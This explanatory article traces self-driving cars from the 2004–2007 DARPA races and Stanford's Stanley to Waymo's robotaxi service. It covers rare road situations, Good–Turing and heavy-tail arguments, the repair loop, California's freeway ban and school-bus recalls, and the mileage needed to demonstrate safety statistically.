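# Why self-driving cars took so long: from the DARPA races to commercial robotaxis

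## From the 2004 desert race to paid driverless rides

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates using data from sensors such as cameras, radar and lasers. Research on such vehicles goes back decades, but today's industry grew out of three races held in 2004, 2005 and 2007 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. Google hired engineers from those races and started its own project in 2009, which later became Waymo. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

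In the 2005 race, five robot vehicles covered 132 miles of desert with nobody inside. The public could not buy a ride in a driverless car until 2020. By late November 2026, Waymo's cars were driving about 6 million miles a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Americans drive roughly 60 billion miles a week, so the driverless share is about one mile in ten thousand.

A technology's lag is the time between its first working demonstration and some stated later point, such as the first sale or widespread use. Its length can vary greatly depending on the start and end points chosen. The first driverless service open to the public came fifteen years after the 2005 race, but about five years after the first driverless trip on a public street.

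### Terms

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which covers most of the driver-assistance systems on sale, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system does all the driving within stated limits and needs no human to take over, so if something fails, the car has to reach a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system would do all the driving without those limits, and nobody sells a car that has one.

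A Level 4 system may drive only within its operating area, the set of places, road types, speeds and weather conditions that engineers call the "operational design domain". A car can be Level 4 on dry suburban streets in Phoenix and unfit to drive in a Boston snowstorm. In California the operating area also has legal force. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which regulates passenger services in the state, approved a safety plan that Waymo had updated because it had expanded its operating area in Northern and Southern California and wanted to use a new vehicle, the Ojai.

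A safety driver is a trained person who sits in a test car and takes over when the system makes a mistake. "Driverless" is narrower than "self-driving" and applies only to a car on public roads with no one inside who can take over. A car with a safety driver is therefore not driverless, even if the safety driver never touches the wheel. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers on request.

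Waymo measures its driving in rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, including those without a passenger. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state commission's data that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

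DARPA created the Grand Challenge to speed up work on unmanned ground vehicles. According to *Stanley*, the 2006 account of the 2005 winner by Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, a vehicle had to cross a desert course of up to 175 miles in less than ten hours without human intervention. Teams saw their robots only at the start and, if they finished, at the end.

DARPA's race on 13 March 2004 offered a $1 million prize on a 142-mile course from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the fifteen vehicles that qualified came close to finishing. The best, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, left the road at a hairpin turn after 7.32 miles, about 5 percent of the way, and got stuck on the embankment. Others ended their runs on a rock or a steep hill. Tom Strat, the deputy program manager, saw that some vehicles followed the satellite waypoints accurately but could not detect obstacles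 ahead, while others reacted to obstacles that did not exist.

DARPA repeated the race on 8 October 2005 over a 131.6-mile loop from Primm and doubled the prize. Of the 195 teams that registered, 23 raced, and all but one got further than Sandstorm had in 2004. Five finished. The Stanford Racing Team's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds at an average of 19.1 mph. Two Carnegie Mellon cars, Sandstorm and H1ghlander, finished in 7 hours 5 minutes and 7 hours 14 minutes, followed by a Louisiana insurance company's car in 7 hours 30 minutes. The fifth finisher, a 30,000-pound truck named TerraMax, spent the night idling on the course and finished the next day with a time of 12 hours 51 minutes. This was over the time limit, so some accounts count only four finishers.

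Many of the eighteen vehicles that dropped out did so because of mundane problems. Vibration loosened a wire and cut off one car's laser scanner. Another's brake motor burned out while officials held it at a stop, and dust caused a third to detect false obstacles within a mile of the start.

DARPA had also removed several of the hardest parts of driving from the test. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of 2,935 waypoints with the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit for each stretch, so no robot had to choose a route. The robots didn't have to avoid moving obstacles either. When a faster robot caught up with a slower one, officials paused the slower one so the other could steer around it. A chase vehicle followed each robot and could stop it by radio.

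### How Stanley drove

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on its roof and six computers in its trunk. DARPA had told competitors that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the whole course, so Sebastian Thrun's Stanford team treated the race as a software problem. They wrote about thirty modules that ran in parallel and passed information in one direction, from the sensors to maps of the terrain, then to a planned path, and finally to the steering wheel, throttle and brakes.

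Stanley relied on a good estimate of its position and tilt, which it made by combining satellite positioning, an inertial sensor and the rotation of its wheels a hundred times a second. On a paved test road, the position estimate was only 1.7 meters off after 1.3 kilometers without a satellite signal.

The terrain maps came from five laser range finders, which pointed forward and down at slightly different angles. Each sweep of a laser returned 181 distance readings. As the car moved, successive sweeps built up a three-dimensional cloud of points on the ground ahead. The software divided that ground into a grid and labeled each cell. A cell was occupied if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, drivable if it contained readings but no such pair, and unknown if it contained no readings. The team tried a threshold of 15 centimeters.

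On raw data, this rule marked 12.6 percent of known drivable ground as blocked. The lasers struck the ground up to 30 meters ahead, so an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimated tilt could shift the points enough to make a flat road look as if a wall crossed it. Better positioning hardware could have removed the error, but it cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that the height errors followed a pattern: they grew with the time that had passed between two readings. The team modeled the measured height difference as a normal distribution whose variance rises in proportion to that elapsed time, and replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one. A cell counts as an obstacle only if

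P( |Z₁ − Z₂| > δ ) > α

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights of the two points, δ is the critical height and α is a confidence threshold. A 20-centimeter step between readings from nearly the same instant is good evidence of a rock. The same step between readings taken further apart may be nothing but drift in the position estimate.

To set δ, α and the parameters of the error model, the team had a person drive the car over clear ground. The software labeled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacle, then changed the parameters one at a time and kept any change that improved the match with these labels. The labels were crude, since much of the ground at the sides was flat and drivable, but they were good enough. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent, while the share of roadside ground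 marked as obstacle hardly changed (22.6 to 22.0 percent).

With lasers alone, Stanley was still too slow. The lasers detected obstacles reliably out to about 22 meters, which allowed safe driving at up to 25 mph, but the team estimated from the 2004 course that it needed 35 mph. At that speed a car covers 22 meters in about 1.4 seconds. A color camera reached beyond 70 meters, but a desert road's appearance changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens, so the team could not define in advance what a road looked like.

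They solved this by using the lasers to train the camera software while the car drove. The software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 meters ahead that the lasers had found drivable, located it in the camera image, and used the pixels inside as examples of drivable surface. It summarized these pixels as a handful of color distributions (Gaussians in red, green and blue). Any pixel further up the image whose color came close to one of these distributions counted as drivable if its region connected to the patch. The software adjusted the stored distributions gradually as the light changed. When the surface changed abruptly, it added new ones and dropped the least used. When Stanley moved from pavement to grass at the qualifying event, the camera module adapted in under a second.

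Stanley's team used the camera to control speed but not steering. Grass beside a paved road is drivable, but the camera module would reject it because of its color until the car was on it. If the camera found no drivable corridor out to 40 meters, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, which was slow enough to rely on the lasers.

Steering worked from a smoothed version of DARPA's route. Ten times a second, a planner compared candidate paths that shifted the car left or right of that line, some gently and some as a swerve, and penalized those that hit obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. Keeping to the middle was valuable in itself, because rocks, brush and fence posts mostly lie along the edges. A short formula then turned the path into a wheel angle:

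steering angle = ψ + arctan( k·x / u )

Here ψ is the direction of the path relative to the car, x is the car's sideways distance from the path, u is its speed and k is a constant. The wheels point along the path when x is zero. Otherwise, the second term turns them toward the path, less sharply at higher speed, and a small error shrinks exponentially.

Stanley drove at the lowest of three recommended speeds. The path planner based its recommendation on DARPA's speed limits and the sharpness of upcoming turns. A health monitor recommended a lower speed when the satellite signal or a component failed. A third module responded to slope and roughness. Because the jolt from a bump grows in proportion to speed, this module cut its recommended speed when a jolt exceeded a set limit, then raised it gradually as the car travelled on. It could not soften the first rut, but ruts tend to come in groups,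 so it reduced the jolts from later ones. The team derived the jolt limit and how quickly speed recovered from recordings of a human driving on rough ground.

Speed control probably decided the race. Stanley ran 68.2 percent of the course at speeds fixed beforehand by the route file and the curves. Rough or steep ground slowed it on 18.1 percent of the course, and the camera slowed it on 13.1 percent. The team calculated that without the camera module, Stanley would have been limited to 25 mph and would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, level with Sandstorm's time.

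Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times during the run, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds each time. The resulting time stamp errors put phantom obstacles on its map, and four times it swerved hard to avoid them, once driving up onto the berm at the roadside. The swerves did no serious harm in the desert, but a similar one beside oncoming traffic might have been fatal.

Before the race, the team had tested with a safety driver who could catch computer glitches and take full control at any moment. It measured progress mainly by the average distance between failures that forced the driver to intervene, which rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The last 418 miles before the qualifying event, including a single run of 200 miles, passed without any failure, and the team then froze the software. That was ample testing for a desert race, but 418 miles is far too few to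 show how often a car would crash on public roads.

### Traffic, and what the races left unsolved

Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that the main gap in their result was that Stanley could not drive in traffic. It also could not tell tall grass from rocks. DARPA's next competition, the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, tested driving in traffic. It took place on a closed air force base in Victorville, California, on a course of about 60 miles through a mock town. DARPA had planned for twenty finalists but admitted only eleven, chiefly because it did not want the others near people. The eleven robots shared the streets with about three dozen cars driven by people, and all had to obey California's traffic laws.

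Six of the eleven finished, four of them within the six-hour limit. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in about 4 hours 10 minutes, at roughly 14 mph, and Stanford's Junior came second. Junior needed abilities that Stanley had lacked. Its sensors faced in every direction, and its main laser swept 64 lines around the car ten times a second. To find moving objects, its software compared successive sweeps and looked for places that had just been empty and were now occupied. If the car was blocked for too long, a timer gradually relaxed the driving rules until the planner could find a way around. Of the five robots that failed, two had run-ins with buildings, one collided with another robot in a traffic circle, one froze at an intersection, and one froze at the entrance to the circle.

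In *Toward Robotic Cars*, Thrun (2010) judged both competitions "far simpler than everyday driving". He thought the main elements of autonomous driving (perception, planning and control) were in place, and he listed what was still missing.

The first item on the list was rare changes to the road. Roads open and close, lanes move, and construction zones block lanes and alter traffic flow, and none of the races had tested a car on any of this. The second was reliability. Thrun held that a robotic car must equal or surpass human drivers, and that every part of it, from sensors and computers to the operating system, would have to become "orders of magnitude more reliable". The last was people's comfort in such a car. He treated this as a matter for design research, which would have to work out what information to show the person inside and how to divide control between person and machine. He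 also asked how to use human skill in situations that the technology could not handle.

Thrun's list has held up well, especially the item about construction zones. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the agency acted after three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and after a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles on another freeway. It also cited similar incidents in May, which earlier corrective steps had not ended. Waymo then paused its freeway rides across the country, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Sixteen years of work had plainly not solved the problem, although the incidents alone don't show how often Waymo's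 cars handle construction zones correctly.

Remote assistance, in which staff advise a stuck car from a distance, has become a workable way to provide human help. Waymo's California fleet needed it about 4 times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's figures.

Thrun predicted the order of events less accurately. He expected robotic driving to begin on highways, "by far the easiest environments", and to reach door-to-door taxi service later. Waymo instead began selling driverless rides on city streets in 2020 and didn't open freeway rides to the public until November 2025.

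### From Google's project to half a million rides a week

Thrun took his work to Google, where the self-driving project began in 2009. By October 2010 its cars had covered 140,000 miles with safety drivers on board. The first driverless trip on public roads was in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. Google spun the project off as Waymo in December 2016. In late 2017 Waymo began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, at first with an employee in the back.

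Waymo started charging fares in December 2018, when it opened a ride service called Waymo One to a few hundred people in the Phoenix suburbs. These cars still carried safety drivers. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides in the Phoenix area to the general public, having previously offered them only to a small group of selected riders. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, a city with hills and dense traffic. Waymo announced in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week. It was then operating in ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

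| Date | Event | Person in the car able to take over | Paying passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2004 | First DARPA race: best car covers 7.32 of 142 miles | No (closed course) | No |
| 8 October 2005 | Second DARPA race: five vehicles finish 131.6 miles | No (closed course) | No |
| 3 November 2007 | Urban Challenge: six robots finish a course with traffic | No (closed course) | No |
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving project | Yes | No |
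| October 2015 | First driverless trip on public roads, in Austin | No | No |
| December 2018 | Waymo One opens in the Phoenix suburbs | Yes | Yes |
| 8 October 2020 | Driverless service opens to the public in the Phoenix area | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless service throughout San Francisco | No | Yes |
| March 2026 | Waymo reports 500,000 paid rides a week | No | Yes |

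### Three lags from one history

A driverless car first finished the desert race on 8 October 2005, and the first driverless service open to the public began on 8 October 2020, exactly fifteen years later. These are the natural dates for measuring how long a striking demonstration takes to become a service the public can buy.

The weak point of the fifteen-year figure is its starting date. Stanley showed only that a computer could follow a desert track, and driving a taxi is much harder. Counting from the Urban Challenge, the first of the races with moving traffic, shortens the lag to the Phoenix service to 12 years and 11 months. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van crossed the United States with its computer steering for about 98 percent of the way, while the researchers on board worked the pedals. Counting from that trip would add ten years to the fifteen, but it was a weak demonstration of computer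 driving because the van needed a human on the pedals.

The Phoenix service opened to the public just under five years after the Austin trip of October 2015. Both involved nearly the same thing, a driverless car carrying a passenger on a public street, so the gap is the time between doing it once and offering it to anyone who asks. It leaves out the decade of work that made the Austin trip possible.

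The longest of the three lags, about 20 years and 5 months, runs from the 2005 race to Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026. Waymo chose to announce that round number, and a lower threshold gives a shorter lag. Waymo was already providing 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to Oh, a reporter at Sherwood News, and measuring to that date would give 18 years and 7 months.

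## Rare road situations and the miles needed to meet them

Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles with safety drivers by October 2010. The first public driverless service opened in 2020, fifteen years after the 2005 race, so about two-thirds of that time passed after computers could handle ordinary driving. Much of the remaining work concerned very rare situations.

Road events follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few kinds are common and a very large number are rare. Red lights, merging cars and pedestrians at crosswalks appear on nearly every trip. A mattress sliding off a truck, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, may come up once in many thousands of miles. But there are so many rare kinds that a car driving all day keeps meeting some of them.

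*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the problem to the rarity of dangerous events and to the many variables in a road scene, which can combine in endless ways. This makes the last fraction of a percent hard to reach. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels rare-situation data, told Tech Brew (2026) that executives would be comfortable if the bar were 99.9 percent, but that many carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997 percent. Moving from 99.9 to 99.997 percent means removing 97 percent of the remaining failures, which are the ones engineers have seen least.

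### How slowly the unknown shrinks

A company can estimate from its own records how much it has yet to see. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out the method while attacking Germany's Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a modern version:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

The chance that the next event on the road is of a kind not yet in the log is about N₁/n, where n is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. Deleting a random event from the log leaves no example of its kind only if that kind appeared once, and the chance of picking such an event is N₁/n. The next event on the road is likewise compared with a log that doesn't include it, and that log is only one event longer.

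Suppose an imaginary fleet meets one unusual event every 1,000 miles. The second most common kind occurs a quarter as often as the most common, the third a ninth as often, and the kth 1/k² as often. This is not an extreme tail, since the ten most common kinds make up 94 percent of the events. The expected results, rounded, are:

| Miles driven | Unusual events logged | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Chance the next event is new | Miles between new kinds |
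|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 13 | 7 | 7% | 14,500 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 138 | 69 | 0.7% | 145,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,380 | 690 | 0.07% | 1.45 million |

Driving a hundred times as far makes meeting a new kind of rare situation only ten times less likely. At Waymo's 6 million miles a week, a fleet with a billion miles behind it would still meet about four new kinds every week. These figures depend on how common each kind is relative to the others. If there were 1,000 kinds, all equally common, the chance that the next event was a new kind would drop from 90 percent after 100 events to under 0.005 percent after 10,000.

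The formula assumes that every event is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, but driving doesn't fit that assumption. When a fleet enters a new city or drives through its first school term, the mix of situations changes, so an estimate based on its old log will understate how often it meets unfamiliar ones. A system also learns little from meeting a situation once, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the calculation to kinds of situation that a system has met too few times to handle reliably.

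### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, compared two cases in slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). In both, a test fleet drives a billion miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, for a total of about 1,000 surprises.

A billion miles of testing helps less when there are many kinds of surprise and each is very rare. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the fleet meets each of them about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the fleet meets only about 1 percent of them. Fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles, more than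 200 years of driving at Waymo's pace in November 2026.

The failure rate is the same whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000, so a company can't use it to tell which case it is in. It can use the Good-Turing count, which is the number of logged surprises that are the only one of their kind. Out of 1,000 logged surprises, that count would be practically zero with 100 kinds and about 990 with 100,000.

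In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work if rare situations follow a heavy-tailed distribution. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide because the distribution's true shape has to be measured. He suggested generalizing from road data to whole classes of unusual situations.

The arithmetic is sound, but it counts every kind of rare situation as a separate bug that needs its own fix. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane will cope with a mattress, a sofa or a moose even if it has never met one before. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) likewise notes that some rare cases are easy even if they never came up in development, while others, such as a pedestrian almost hidden from view, stay hard however much data there is. The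 rare situations that hurt people are those that are new to the car and that its general habits handle badly. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, so these situations are probably much rarer than strange situations overall. They still occur, though, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that makers cannot ignore the risk that remains after launch. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers to keep collecting evidence from the field and acting on it.

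### The repair loop

Developers work through the tail by repeating a cycle.

1. Drive. Cars cover public roads and record what their sensors detected and what the software decided.
2. Log a failure. A takeover by the safety driver, a sudden stop, a call to remote assistance, a police citation or a stranger's video points engineers to a stretch of the recording.
3. Rebuild it in simulation. Engineers turn the recording into a simulated scene and let changed software drive through it. The simulated traffic has to react, because a car that brakes earlier also changes what the driver behind does.
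4. Vary it. Engineers alter speeds, distances, light and weather so that the fix covers a family of events. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, gives one combination that can produce a dangerous case: rain of at least 20 millimeters an hour, a bend with a radius under 100 meters, a speed over 100 kilometers an hour, and hard braking by the third vehicle ahead.
5. Change the software.
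6. Retest everything. A change that improves one behavior can spoil another, so the new version has to pass the old scenes as well as the new one.
7. Release, usually to part of the fleet first.

When the cars drive again, they run different software. Koopman (2025) noted in a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

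Learned perception changed the fifth step. The Stanford team could define an obstacle for Stanley as two nearby points that differed too much in height, but no one can write such a rule for a cyclist carrying a ladder. Engineers instead collect labeled examples and retrain a neural network, which handles variety far better. However, rare cases are scarce in the training data. Retraining can also change behavior in situations engineers did not mean to affect, so the sixth step takes more work.

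In 2025 and 2026 developers handed more of the driving to large driving models, networks that learn from recorded driving to turn sensor data into a planned path. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers and so has a stake, explains in *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* why such learning slows down. Several choices may be safe in any scene, but the recording shows only the one the driver made. Rare scenes have only a handful of recordings, so the model has trouble separating what mattered from what was incidental.

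Generated simulations have changed the third and fourth steps. A generative model, similar to those that make video, can produce camera and laser data for a scene no car has ever recorded, so engineers no longer have to wait for a car to encounter it. But someone still has to think of the scene, and the generated version may be wrong in exactly the detail that would have fooled the real car.

### What California's takeover reports measured

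Since 2014 California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report every year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern, which the industry calls a "disengagement". According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. The reports can be used to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the department warns that it did not design them for comparing companies.

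The measure has the same form as the one Stanley's team used before the desert race, which worked well because one group was testing one car on similar ground. It does not work for comparing companies. Drivers take over when they judge that something might go wrong, so a company that tells its drivers to step in early scores worse than one whose drivers wait. Drivers also take over more often on dense streets than on quiet ones. A company that seeks out rare situations, as the repair loop requires, will score worse than one that repeats an easy route.

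The reports also leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit, which Waymo holds for its commercial service. Their takeover count is the same whether a thousand takeovers share one cause, which takes a single repair, or have different causes, which points to Koopman's heavier tail.

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that shift reporting toward system failures, immobilized cars, hard braking, collisions and miles driven, with some provisions taking effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department's earlier proposal defined hard braking as losing at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) of speed while slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a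 limit of 35 mph or higher. Unlike takeovers, hard braking does not depend on how nervous a safety driver is, though it still depends on the traffic.

### A smaller operating area, a shorter tail

A company can also avoid driving in the conditions that produce the most kinds of rare situations. The overall rate of surprises is the sum of the rates of each kind, so keeping cars out of snow removes every snow-related kind at once, without the company having to solve any of them.

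Waymo used this method in the spring of 2026. It reported a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had not finished a software fix, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Every affected car had the interim change by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

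Keeping a car within set limits fails if the car cannot tell where those limits lie. A storm can flood a road in minutes, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* lists enforcing one's own limits among the jobs that human drivers used to do. Expansion makes this harder, because a new city or road type brings back rare situations that the old limits had excluded. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities running into situations for which they had no set response. On the Fourth of July, Waymo cars were immobilized in heavy San Francisco traffic.

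A larger fleet also meets rare events more often. At 6 million miles a week, a fleet meets a once-in-10-million-mile event about every twelve days. Koopman made the same point to Business Insider, in remarks that appear in The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. He argued that what matters is whether companies can fix problems as fast as they find them, and they had not done so with floods and construction zones.

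### Freeway construction zones

Freeways have no crosswalks or cross traffic, but everything happens faster, and a car that is unsure what to do creates a new danger if it stops in a live lane. Freeways also have construction zones, which Thrun warned about in 2010.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and eventually allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

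In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that on 11 April one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and that five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes under construction. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quoted a passenger's online post saying that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

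Its engineers named two causes. In some circumstances the software failed to recognize the construction zone. In others it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards and too little to staying out of the zone. Better perception would fix only the first problem, because a car with perfect sensors could still rank the dangers wrongly.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the software of 3,871 vehicles, began installing the new version on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Some freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and public rides returned in late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run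 on freeways again*. This repair cycle took about ten weeks, from the Bay Area incidents to the return of passengers.

The fix held for a little over three months. The incursion on US 101 that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways happened on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. In footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), an officer cuts across the Waymo car's path to slow it.

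The 11 November order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles covers driverless testing as well as rides. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo replied that the US 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated". It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To get the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department had set no timetable when Potter wrote in mid-November.

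Neither the state nor Waymo has said publicly whether the November failures had the same causes as those in May. The repair may not have worked, or "construction zone" may cover many kinds of events. If so, a missed sign at a ramp, cones between two lanes, and a line of patrol cars with no cones would each need their own examples, and logging them under one heading would understate how many kinds of rare situations there are.

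When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the mistake is usually limited to one car, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so a gap in it can send seven of them into roadworks on a single day.

### Stopped school buses

School buses are common, and every US state requires drivers to stop on a two-lane road when one is loading children. Waymo's trouble with them came from its process for fixing driving errors.

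Waymo's software already tried not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, with both features active, a car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The older feature had not caused this behavior before the release. Retesting everything, the sixth step of the loop, is meant to catch such side effects but missed this one.

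Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of a robotaxi illegally passing a stopped school bus on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

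In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman observed that most reports came from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras, so failures elsewhere may have gone unrecorded. He also reported that Waymo had refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving during school bus hours. Human drivers break school bus laws an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026), but Koopman's rough calculation put Waymo's rate of violations at perhaps ten times the human rate.

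The fix did not end the incidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the sequence in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

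The software had made the cautious choice, and a person overruled it. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, uses the incident to warn about the solution he himself prefers for rare situations. He argues that there are too many to train a car on all of them, so remote staff must handle the rest, and their mistakes become part of the car's safety record. On 25 March another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin school bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

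## How many miles would prove a driverless car safe

Improving how a car handles rare situations lowers its failure rate, but a company also has to show how low the rate is. The direct way is to drive a known distance and count the failures. This works well for common failures but poorly for deaths, which are so rare that a test fleet may never record one.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of failing in every mile. Its reliability per mile is R = 1 − F. If the miles are independent of one another, its chance of completing n miles without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. An unreliable car can have a clean run by luck, but such luck becomes less likely with every mile. A tester therefore picks a confidence level C, such as 95 percent, and drives until a car at the limit of acceptable reliability would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean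 run. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the distance:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95 percent confidence the formula therefore reduces to

n ≈ 3 / F

Showing that a car fails no more than once in 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 miles without a failure.

Stanley drove its last 418 test miles before the 2005 qualifying event without a failure. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only failure rates higher than about one in 140 miles (3 divided by 418). A car that failed once every 200 miles on average would still have had a 12 percent chance of driving 418 miles without a failure.

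Human drivers set a far harder standard. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million miles. By the formula, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match that rate. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance.

Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail the test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74 percent chance. The test can continue after a death, but the first raises the required distance to 435 million miles and the second raises it to 578 million.

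### RAND's three questions

The 275 million figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from RAND, a US policy research organization, on whether test driving could establish that self-driving cars are safe. By then, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the formula above, that record ruled out only death rates more than 200 times the human rate.

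Kalra and Paddock asked three statistical questions and answered each for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. To convert miles into years, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, or 21.9 million miles a year.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
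| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

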